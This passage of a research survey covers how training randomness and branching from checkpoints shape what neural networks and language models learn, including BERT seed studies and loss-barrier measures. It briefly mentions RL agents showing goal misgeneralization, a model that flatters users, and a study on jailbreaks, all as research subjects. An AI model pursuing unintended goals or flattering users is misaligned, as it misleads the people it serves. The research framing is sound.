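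Escondo and Ferguson (2026), in *Summarizing Populations*, measured the effect of this choice in a simpler system, where populations of 1,000 short strings of ones and zeros evolved towards the best possible string. Replays from a single ancestor on the surviving lineage consistently gave higher potentiation than replays from complete copies of the population. Replays from the most common type at each point gave lower values, because a promising new mutation is usually still rare. Escondo and Ferguson conclude that the 2023 study probably overestimated potentiation.

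A fair comparison therefore needs complete copies of the population from failed runs as well as successful ones. Ferguson, Ofria and Bohm (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, met these conditions in a very simple model. Each organism was a single whole number, and a population had to pass through five harmful mutations before a sixth brought a large benefit. Out of 500 runs, they randomly chose ten that never gained the benefit and ten that gained it once, and added all four that gained it twice. They ran 1,000 replays from every fourth generation of each chosen run, then 10,000 from every generation of one run of each kind.

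In the failed example, the chance of success briefly rose above 50 per cent. The population then lost its most advanced mutants, and the chance fell below 10 per cent and never recovered. If the researchers had replayed only successful runs, they could have mistaken a temporary rise like this one for a sign that success was assured. Ferguson and colleagues consider the large jumps in the 2023 study valid for the individual programs, but think the method missed intermediate stages in how the populations changed.

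A training run usually has one current model rather than a population, so a complete checkpoint avoids the bias that comes from following a surviving lineage. Choosing runs because they produced the trait being studied still introduces bias. If researchers replay a model's training because it flatters users, they should expect the potentiation of flattery to rise during training.

### The larger study

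Four lineages were too few to show whether large jumps were common. For a doctoral dissertation, *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, Ferguson (2024) repeated the experiment with more populations and a harder task. The paths were now completely random, so an organism could no longer rely on the first turn being to the left. Learning evolved in 50 of 4,000 populations (1.25 per cent).

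Ferguson replayed all 50 successful lineages. To save computing time, the coarse search began where learning first appeared and moved back 50 steps at a time until potentiation fell to 20 per cent or less. Each replay started with a full population of identical copies, which prevented the early extinctions that had ended some replays in 2023.

In every lineage, potentiation rose by 20 points or more in at least one step. The largest single-step rise in each lineage averaged 42 points, and the highest was 88. In 30 lineages, that step consisted of one mutation. Where several mutations had occurred together, Ferguson ran further replays with every combination of them. In 14 more lineages, exactly one of the mutations significantly raised potentiation by itself. In two others, two mutations were each lethal alone but together produced a viable organism with a much better chance of evolving learning.

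By Ferguson's test, the largest rise was statistically significant in all 50 lineages. However, the test is valid only if the two steps were chosen in advance, and Ferguson had picked the largest of about 50 differences. When potentiation is near one half, luck alone can easily produce a largest difference of around 20 points. A simple correction for 50 comparisons requires a p-value of about 0.001 or less, which 32 of the lineages met. Large jumps were therefore common, but the evidence for the smallest ones is weak. Fresh replays from the steps on either side of each jump would give a better estimate of its size.

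The larger study also found no warning sign that a mutation would be important. Ferguson had expected the important mutations to be mostly harmful or neutral, because a beneficial mutation would probably have spread anyway. In 28 of the 50 lineages, the important step had no significant effect on fitness. It was beneficial in 21 and harmful in one, by less than 1 per cent. It left the organism's class of behaviour unchanged in 43 lineages.

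For comparison, Ferguson replayed ten lineages that had not evolved learning, two from each of the other classes of behaviour. Their largest rise in the potentiation of learning over 50 steps averaged 7.6 points, compared with 56 in the successful lineages. But their largest rise in the potentiation of the behaviour each was most likely to end with averaged 41 points. Large rises therefore also occur when researchers follow a lineage towards a result other than learning.

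One of the ten reached a 46 per cent chance of evolving learning and then lost it. Ferguson suggests that such cases should be about as common as successes, since half of all lineages that reach 50 per cent should go on to fail. There would be fewer if potentiation usually jumps well past 50 per cent in one step. Even if 50 of the 3,950 unsuccessful populations were near misses, a random sample of ten would have only about a 12 per cent chance of including one. Researchers would have to replay hundreds of failures to learn whether single mutations can ruin a promising lineage as suddenly as others create one.

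## When training runs from one checkpoint diverge

Ferguson's replays counted how often one trait returned, but researchers who replay neural network training have mostly measured how different two networks become overall when they start from the same checkpoint and train with different random choices. They train a network for *k* steps, copy it, train both copies to the end with different data orders, and compare the finished networks. Repeating this for several values of *k* gives an analytic replay.

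### Branching and the loss barrier

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced this method for image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained each copy with a different data order and different augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flipping them).

To compare two finished copies, the researchers examined the straight line between their weights. Each point on the line is a network whose weights are a mixture of the two, such as 30 per cent of the first network's and 70 per cent of the second's. If every mixture performs about as well as the originals, both networks lie in the same low region of the loss, or basin. If some mixtures perform badly, a ridge separates the networks. The loss barrier is the height of that ridge:

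barrier = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − αL(w₁) − (1 − α)L(w₂) ]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two networks' weights, L is the loss, and α is the first network's share of the mixture. The last two terms give the loss we would expect if it changed linearly from one network to the other. In the invented example below, the networks have losses of 0.20 and 0.30.

| First network's share | Expected loss | Actual loss of the mixture | Excess |
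|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.700 | 0.425 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 1.050 | 0.800 |
| 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |

The barrier is the largest excess, 0.80. Frankle and colleagues used a similar measure based on error. They subtracted the two networks' mean error from the highest error on the line, and called a network stable if the result was below 2 per cent.

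Only a small network for reading handwritten digits was stable from the first step. When the researchers copied larger networks before any training, the worst mixtures did no better than random guessing. The larger networks all became stable later. ResNet-20, which sorted small photographs into ten categories, became stable after about 3 per cent of its training, and ResNet-50, which used a much larger collection of images, after about 20 per cent.

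Copies that branch late also have less time to move apart, which could have explained the result. To check, the researchers trained copies of two networks for the length of a full run after the branch, whatever the value of *k*. The barriers hardly changed, so the result depended on the state of the network at the branch.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) applies the method to language models. Each branch resumes from the saved weights and running averages of recent gradients, then trains on the same remaining text as the original run, in a new order. A third run, with different initial weights, shows how far apart unrelated models would be.

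### The early sensitive phase

In these experiments, the copies receive different random choices at every step after the branch, so the result combines the effect of continuing noise with the sensitivity of training itself. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained both copies on the same batches in the same order, with exactly repeatable arithmetic, and altered the weights of one copy once. Unaltered copies finished exactly the same, so any difference at the end came from that change.

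The researchers varied when they made the change and how large it was, relative to the size of the network's initial weights. Some changes went in the direction in which one extra batch would have moved the weights, and others in random directions. The researchers used four measures of how far the copies had diverged:

- Weight distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding weights.
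- The loss barrier is the one defined above, on the training data.
- The barrier after matching allows for the fact that the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. The researchers reordered one network's units to resemble the other's as closely as possible, then measured the barrier again.
- Representational distance compares the networks' internal activity on the same inputs, just before the final output. It is 0 if the patterns match perfectly and π/2 if they are unrelated.

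At the start of training, a change of 0.01 per cent, or even a change to a single weight, produced a large barrier between copies of ResNet-20. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when made just 0.5 per cent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, of about 10 per cent, produced any barrier.

Reordering the units did not reduce the barriers, and earlier and larger changes also produced larger differences in internal activity. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, though they can't rule out that a better matching method would have lowered the barriers. All the networks correctly classified between 88 and 90 per cent of test images. Tiny early changes therefore affected which basin a network ended up in but had little effect on its final accuracy.

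Using a wider network with fewer layers reduced the early sensitivity, as did raising the learning rate more slowly at the start. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the barriers. The evidence on batch size is unclear, because larger batches improve stability according to the paper's main text but reduce it according to its appendix.

### Fine-tuning from pretrained checkpoints

Post-training starts from a pretrained model, not from random weights. Kwok and colleagues tested this case too, by repeating the experiment with fine-tuning.

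More pretraining generally made fine-tuning more stable in image networks. In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was pretrained on one set of images and fine-tuned on another. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, changes of up to 1 per cent left almost no barrier. From a checkpoint only 0.24 per cent of the way through pretraining, the network behaved more like one trained from scratch.

Language models did not follow this pattern. The researchers fine-tuned MultiBERT, a model with public checkpoints, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. In two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. In one of these, judging whether a sentence answers a question, the last checkpoint also gave the best accuracy after fine-tuning, at 91 per cent compared with 84 per cent from the first. OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, also became less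 stable with more pretraining when the researchers fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pretraining fits a model too closely to its original data, but they have not tested this. They also averaged each fine-tuning result over only two runs. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that a heavily pretrained language model will respond the same way to every fine-tuning run.

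### Weight distance and behaviour

Two networks can have very different weights and behave identically. Take a tiny network with two hidden units, each applying the same function *f*, whose output is 2*f*(3*x*) + 5*f*(*x*). Swapping the units gives 5*f*(*x*) + 2*f*(3*x*), which is the same function, but the list of weights changes from (3, 1, 2, 5) to (1, 3, 5, 2), a distance of √26, or about 5.1. Averaging the two networks' weights gives a network that computes 7*f*(2*x*), which is generally a different function. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have a loss barrier between them as well as a large distance, which is why Kwok and colleagues measured the barrier again after matching the units.

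Their fine-tuning results show that copies of a model can end up far apart with no barrier between them. When they changed the weights of ResNet-50 by 0.001 per cent near the start of fine-tuning, the copies finished about 39 units apart. A change a thousand times larger left them about 40 units apart. The barrier was zero in both cases.

Networks in the same basin, with a zero barrier between them, can still give different answers to individual examples. *Flat oceans* (2026) therefore measures both the rise in loss along the line between networks from one checkpoint and how far the mixtures' outputs are from those of the original networks.

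Overall accuracy can also hide differences. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes making tiny changes to a language model's checkpoints and then continuing training. A change at step 2,000 altered 28 of the model's 200 answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but accuracy stayed at 56 per cent. Each PIQA question has two options, so 14 answers must have become right and 14 wrong. The same kind of change at step 4,000 altered no answers. The training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not reveal this difference in sensitivity between the checkpoints.

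In the same experiments, changes to the optimizer's running averages affected later training as strongly as changes to the weights, so a replay needs to restore both the averages and the weights.

### Why runs with the same seed can differ

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, a common number format. The sum (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ comes out as 0, because the small number is lost to rounding when it is added to the large one. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 10⁻⁶.

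A graphics processor, or GPU, divides long sums among hundreds of small processors that work in parallel. It does this, for example, when computing gradients for attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the others. In the fastest versions of this computation, each processor adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on timing, which the seed does not control.

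The resulting differences are tiny, but training can amplify them. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 100 image classifiers for each source of randomness while holding the other sources fixed.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points | Images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
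| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| GPU calculations only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Leaving only the GPU calculations uncontrolled produced about as much variation as using new initial weights. Summers and Dinneen then changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. In one pair of runs that differed only by this change, the accuracies were more than 10 percentage points apart after three passes through the data, and finished at 90.0 and 90.12 per cent. Over many runs, the change caused nearly as much variation as the other sources. Any difference, however small, seems to grow to roughly the same level, which would explain why the rows of the table are so similar.

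When they introduced randomness only after 50 of the 500 passes, the final accuracies still varied nearly as much as before, although Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 was already stable by that proportion of training. The networks and settings differed, but the result is compatible with an early sensitive phase regardless, because training can settle a network's basin before it settles many of the network's individual answers.

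Language models also diverge when trained with the same seed. To prepare for tests of refusal, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares two new pretraining runs with the same seed, code and settings. The two runs differed from each other about as much as one of them differed from the published model they were meant to reproduce.

### What exact reruns require and cost

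Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish two kinds of exactness. A deterministic calculation gives the same result every time on the same machine. A bitwise-reproducible one gives the same result, down to the last digit, on different kinds of hardware as well. To train a language model of 1.6 billion weights reproducibly, they had to control several things:

- All sums follow a fixed order, both inside each GPU and when machines combine their gradients.
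- The data order depends only on the seed and the dataset. In ordinary software, it can also change with the number of GPUs.
- The program calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, because different chips can generate different sequences from one seed.
- All hardware follows the same rounding rules, including for numbers very close to zero.

With these controls, training on 48 GPUs was about five times slower than with standard optimized software, but anyone can recompute a single step on ordinary hardware and check it against the published run. The team also released a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

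Determinism adds much less overhead on one type of machine. Qiang and colleagues report that the deterministic mode of a widely used attention program slowed the gradient calculation for attention by up to 37.9 per cent, because processors had to wait their turn to add. Their better schedule made that calculation up to 1.28 times faster. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) removed the need to wait by rounding every contribution to a common grid before adding. The processors then add whole numbers, so the sums are exact in any order. A full training step for a language model with a billion weights took within 0.5 per cent of the usual time, and three runs of 2,000 steps produced identical weights.

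Training that is deterministic on one machine is enough for most replay experiments, since researchers can run all the copies on the same hardware. They can then attribute a changed outcome to the one event they altered.

### Language models trained with different seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten public pretraining runs for each of five language-model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with 154 checkpoints per run. Each run has its own initial weights and data order rather than branching from a shared checkpoint, so comparing the runs shows whether models become more alike from different starting points.

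Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the runs at each size. They compared the probabilities that different models gave to the next token, or piece of text, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If one model gives "tea" 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2, and the other gives each 0.5, the divergence using natural logarithms is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19. The divergence would be 0 if the two models' predictions were identical.

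The average divergence passed through four phases.

| Approximate steps | Models' predictions | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Nearly equal probability for every token | Almost unchanged |
| 16–256 | Probabilities approach the overall frequency of each token | Falls sharply |
| 256–2,000 | Models begin to use the preceding text | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | Models get better at using longer contexts | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models |

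The models kept getting better at predicting text throughout these phases, so in the third phase they were improving in different ways. Larger models converged again faster, while the smallest barely did and ended up about as different from each other as they had been before training.

The runs converged most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". They ended further apart on rare tokens than they had started.

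Fehlauer and colleagues note that the learning rate was still rising in the early phases, which may have affected the pattern. They used fewer than 5,000 tokens of English text, and their largest model was small by current standards. The trend with size is encouraging for repeatability, but the experiment can't show how far it continues in larger models.

Van der Wal and colleagues instead compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when all answers match. Agreement between runs peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. If two models would agree on 25 per cent of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent. Runs of the same model size still had similar accuracy.

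Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both were of the largest model size and had sudden rises in loss during training. A developer who trained only one model could have gotten either result without knowing it was unusual.

Each seed in the main set changes both the initial weights and the data order, so these runs can't show which matters more. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses additional PolyPythias runs that change only one of them. It examines how much different kinds of text contribute to learning at each stage, and finds signs that data order causes somewhat more variation than the initial weights do. Summers and Dinneen found no such difference in their image classifiers.

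### How long the initial weights matter

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether the initial weights still affect a network after training. Much like a historical difference experiment, theirs gave the same training to networks with different starting points. They varied the overall size of the random initial weights and measured the gap between the highest and lowest average test accuracy.

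With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, networks with small initial weights reached 85.0 per cent and those with large ones 58.6 per cent, a gap of 26.5 percentage points. All of them fitted the training images almost perfectly. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data made almost no difference. With Adam, a common method that adjusts the step size for each weight, the gap was only 4.3 points.

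Plain gradient descent could also erase the effect. When the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold and added a penalty on large weights, the gap fell to 0.3 points, and with a standard, well-tuned recipe it was zero.

Das and colleagues propose that the influence of the initial weights fades with the total amount of regularization during training, meaning the effects that push networks towards certain solutions regardless of where they began. For plain gradient descent without a penalty, they estimate this total as

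T = (1/b) Σ η²

where b is the batch size, η is the learning rate, and the sum covers all steps. A tenfold higher learning rate raises T a hundredfold. For a fixed number of passes through the data, batches eight times larger lower it 64-fold, because there are also eight times fewer steps. These two changes together should nearly cancel, and the results fit. The gap was 22.8 points with batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.001, and 23.8 points with batches of 128 and a rate of 0.01.

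The experiment varied the size of the initial weights and measured accuracy, so a gap of zero does not mean networks with different seeds become the same. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers differed in accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point, but any two still disagreed on about one image in ten.

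## Runs with equal test scores that learned different rules

Summers and Dinneen's classifiers could have disagreed because they made scattered mistakes on difficult images. Separately trained models may also learn different rules that give the same answers on the ordinary test. That test cannot reveal the difference because its examples resemble the training examples, so researchers need examples on which the rules give different answers.

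### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, started 100 fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Each run trained the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the data order and the initial weights of the new output layer, so the experiment was a parallel replay.

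The training examples came from a large collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. On new pairs from the same collection, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two models gave the same answer for 93.1 per cent of the pairs.

A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear there. McCoy and colleagues therefore also tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose such shortcuts. The table shows how often the models correctly answered that the second sentence does not follow.

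| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest score | Mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so most of the models did worse than chance on these sentences. They averaged 96 per cent on sentences where the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer.

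Every run failed on passive sentences (last row), but how a run handled swapped subjects and objects (first row) depended heavily on the seed. The claim that BERT "relies on word overlap" after fine-tuning is therefore repeatable for passive sentences but contingent for swapped subjects and objects.

Some variation in scores is luck with particular test examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned the standard version of BERT 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but Jordan estimated that it would be only 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar examples. This luck cannot explain the results on swapped subjects and objects, where McCoy and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 17 points. Independent luck on each sentence would give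 at most 5 points, even with only 100 test sentences.

### The output layer and the data order

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated the effects of the two things the seed changes, the initialization of the new output layer and the order of the training data. They used a larger version of BERT with 340 million weights, only 2,048 of them in the output layer. On three small datasets, they combined each of 25 initializations with each of 25 data orders, for 625 runs per dataset. On a larger dataset, they combined 15 of each.

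The table gives the standard deviation of the scores in percentage points. Each task is scored differently, so the values are best compared within a row.

| Task | Training examples | All runs | Runs with the same initialization | Runs with the same data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing paraphrases | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Judging whether a sentence follows | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
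| Judging grammar | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Judging the tone of film reviews | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that initialization and data order contribute about equally to the spread. In the table, fixing either one removes little of it. For paraphrases, the choice of initialization accounts for about 1 − 5.8²/6.1², or 10 per cent, of the variance, and the data order for about 6 per cent. The rest depends on how the two combine, or on other noise such as dropout. The experiment can't separate these, because each combination ran only once. Still, one initialization did unusually well on all four tasks, ranking first on two, second on one and third on one.

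Much of the variation on the small datasets came from runs that failed to learn the task and scored about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer. A developer would notice such a failure on the ordinary test and discard the model, but would not notice the differences between McCoy and colleagues' models.

### Groups of models with different rules

Variation across runs can be gradual, or the runs can fall into separate groups. Hebbar and Hubinger treat these possibilities separately in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. If runs enter stable groups early, a check partway through training could predict how the finished model will behave.

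Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for groups among McCoy and colleagues' 100 models. For each pair of models, they used ordinary MNLI sentences to measure the highest loss barrier on any stretch of the line between the two. An algorithm then grouped the models that had low barriers between them, without using the HANS sentences.

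The algorithm put 12 models in the smaller group. They averaged 83.9 per cent on MNLI, against 84.4 per cent for the rest. On the HANS sentences where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, they averaged 10 per cent, against 30 per cent for the rest.

Neither group fully learned the intended rule. Models in the smaller group treated a sentence largely as an unordered collection of words. Models in the larger group were more sensitive to grammar, but they tended to use a different shortcut, treating any complete clause within a sentence as true. A model using this shortcut would wrongly conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

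For this BERT checkpoint and fine-tuning method, these results give the word-collection rule a potentiation of about 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 6 to 20 per cent.

Group membership explains about 29 per cent of the variance in scores on the word-overlap sentences. The difference between the two groups' averages contributes 0.12 × 0.88 × 20.5², or about 44, to a total variance of about 152. Most of the variance lies within the larger group, whose scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, compared with 3.3 for the smaller group.

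The evidence from the other tasks is weaker:

- In recognizing duplicate questions, 100 new runs also formed two groups. Their scores on questions with rearranged words differed by only 1.2 points, and the ordinary test separated the groups more clearly.
- In judging grammar, 47 of 48 runs formed one group. The remaining model did better than the others on unfamiliar types of sentence, but a single model is little evidence for a second rule.

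Juneja and colleagues also followed the duplicate-question models during fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary moved towards the larger group, while those near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. More training would therefore probably not have merged the groups.

When the researchers trained the new output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model, the barriers shrank and the clear grouping disappeared. Training only that layer leads every run towards the same solution, so all the runs begin full fine-tuning with nearly the same weights.

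### The argument from weight averaging

Experiments with averaged models suggest that fine-tuning can be largely path independent, meaning that chance has little effect on the rules a model learns. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned large image models many times with different settings and averaged their weights. The averaged model was often more accurate than the individual ones. Averaging models separated by a high barrier would have produced a bad model, so these runs probably ended in the same basin. If models in one basin also follow similar rules, as Juneja and colleagues' groups suggest, chance had little influence on what these models learned.

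According to this argument, whether fine-tuning runs learn different rules depends on how much pretraining the model had. With enough pretraining, one set of features may be the most useful for the new task, so every run learns to use it. Otherwise, several sets seem equally useful, and the one a run uses is a matter of chance. On this account, BERT's runs split because its pretraining stopped too early. Very large language models that see most of their training text only once might split for the same reason.

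The evidence for this condition is mixed. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Juneja and colleagues found that its fine-tuned copies did better on HANS and formed no clear groups, as the argument predicts. But the barriers between these copies were about as high as those between the BERT models, which the argument does not predict. Kwok and colleagues' language models also became less stable with more pretraining.

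Successful averaging doesn't show that the runs are the same, either. *When is Model Souping Tasty* examines more than 5,000 averages of two image classifiers that branched from a shared training run at different times. The two classifiers had to be similar enough for the average to work but different enough for it to improve on them. According to *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026), averaging consistently helps on both familiar and unfamiliar data when fine-tuning has moved the two models' weights in similar directions. A gain from averaging is therefore evidence that the runs differ in compatible ways.

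Whether training is path dependent seems to vary by task. Results from image classification support path independence, and results from judging grammar mostly do too. Results from deciding whether one sentence follows from another support path dependence, at least with BERT. Juneja and colleagues suggest that an image classifier can succeed by combining local textures and curves, whereas reading a sentence requires one grammatical structure for the whole sentence. They leave open whether image classifiers also have separate basins with different shortcuts.

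### Agents that prefer a colour or a shape

Seeds can also affect which goal a model appears to pursue. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take, to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

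Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this behaviour in more than 1,000 agents. They simplified the maze, which cut the training time per agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. All the agents learned from scratch, and the seed determined both their initial weights and the mazes they trained in.

In the main experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line, and each then faced 1,000 new mazes. Competent agents took about four steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96. Competent agents stepped on even an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so the researchers said an agent fully preferred an object if it chose that object in 80 per cent of tests.

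Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose it and others chose the gem. The agents were trained in the same way and navigated equally well, but they appeared to differ in whether they chose objects by shape or colour.

The explanation mostly involved colour. The agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel will also approach a green line, so it seems to prefer the shape.

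Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. An agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variance in its preference between the yellow gem and a red line. This supports the explanation well, but some agents did not fit it. One preferred the green line to the red line, but the red line to the yellow gem.

The researchers then trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested them with 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still fully competent. If such agents occur once in 512 runs, a developer who trained ten agents would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing one. The true rate is very uncertain because the researchers found this agent by searching the results for anything unusual.

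### Two-peaked outcomes

When some runs follow one rule and others follow another, their scores can form two separate peaks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* with small language models that learned to turn statements into questions. A model has to move the main auxiliary verb to turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" If it moves the first auxiliary verb instead, it produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

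Both rules fit every question in the training data. Other sentences, which the models only had to copy, gave indirect evidence about grammar. On statements like the one above, a model that consistently uses the correct rule scores 100 per cent, and one that moves the first verb scores 0.

The researchers trained 80 models for each combination of model size and training data. When 90 per cent of the copied sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models scored about 100 per cent and some scored about 0. The three-layer models' scores formed a single peak around 70 per cent, because those models applied neither rule consistently.

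An average can hide this difference. For one mix of training data, the mean was 68.8 per cent even though the models clustered near 0 and 100. The invented example below compares two sets of 80 runs with almost the same mean.

| | One peak | Two peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Evenly spread from 64% to 74% | 55 runs at 100%, 25 at 0% |
| Mean | 69% | 69% |
| Standard deviation | 3 points | 46 points |
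| Runs within 10 points of the mean | 80 | 0 |
| Runs that always use the correct rule | 0 | 55 |

In the two-peaked case, no model scores near the mean. The standard deviation doesn't help much, because one standard deviation above the mean is 115 per cent, an impossible score. A more informative summary would give the success rate (55 of 80 runs), which estimates the potentiation of the correct rule, and list the scores of successful and failed runs separately. A small number of runs can also hide the split. At this success rate, three runs would all have the same outcome about 36 per cent of the time.

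Zhao and colleagues found a case where the mean was also misleading about progress. They trained models to count, then tested them on longer sequences than those in training. As the models became wider, mean accuracy fell and then rose. The mean dipped because fewer runs succeeded, even though accuracy among the successful runs rose throughout.

Two peaks can be an artefact of strict scoring, for example when one wrong digit makes a whole answer count as a failure. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with measures based on the loss, which gives partial credit, and the peaks often remained.

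They also tested a larger pretrained model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. The result depended on how much of the mix consisted of questions:

- With 5 per cent, most of the 80 runs scored near 0 on a multiple-choice test, because they did not answer in the required format.
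- With 10 per cent, some runs stayed near 0 and others reached at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing.
- With more than 20 per cent, all the runs scored around 25 per cent or higher.

The general training loss had only one peak, so it would not have shown which runs had learned the format. A 1.5-billion-weight version learned the format consistently at 10 per cent. Larger models and more relevant data can therefore make a contingent outcome repeatable.

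### Attention patterns behind sudden abilities

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the change inside a model that separates success from failure in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They examined all ten PolyPythias runs at each of the five model sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared at different times in different runs, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

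In each run, the probability of the correct answer rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints. Over the same interval, there were changes in several attention heads, the components that determine how much the model uses each earlier piece of text. The important heads had spread their attention almost evenly before the change. Afterwards, one attended to the previous number and another to the number the model needed to copy.

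To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the researchers copied them from the later checkpoint into the earlier one without changing its weights. Copying the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the ability, which shows that the earlier model could already do most of the task when given the right attention patterns. The researchers chose those heads because each raised the probability of the correct answer, so the result may not hold for a random set.

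Artificial tasks supported this explanation. In one, each symbol depended on three neighbouring symbols in the previous row. With rows of 512 symbols, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they learned the task immediately when the researchers directed their attention to the right symbols. If a task is easy with the right attention pattern and nearly impossible without it, few runs will end with intermediate scores.

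Baherwani and colleagues identified what Ferguson and Lalejini call an actualizing event, the change that immediately produced the ability. They did not find what made one run likely to learn the pattern earlier than another. Restarting runs from checkpoints before the jump would show whether the timing was already settled by then. Baherwani and colleagues also used simple tasks and language models with fewer than a billion weights.

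### Shared checkpoints and fresh starts

These experiments do not all measure potentiation from the same kind of starting point.

| Experiment | Starting weights | What the seed changed |
|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | One BERT checkpoint | New output layer and data order |
| Dodge and colleagues | One checkpoint of the larger BERT | The same two things, varied separately |
| Zhao and colleagues, multiple choice | One Qwen2.5 checkpoint for each model size, with two parts replaced | Random weights in the replaced parts |
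| Zhao and colleagues, questions and counting | Random | Initial weights and data order |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Random | Initial weights and training mazes |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Random | Initial weights and data order |

The BERT experiments show that chance during fine-tuning alone can change the rule a model learns, even when all the pretrained weights are the same. The Qwen2.5 runs also share most of their weights, but replacing a whole attention layer disrupts a model far more than adding a small output layer does. In the runs from scratch, whatever determined the rule could have happened at any point, including the choice of initial weights. McCoy and colleagues expect that repeating BERT's pretraining as well would make the finished models vary even more, but they did not test this.

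## Refusal behaviour in 150 models with known ancestry

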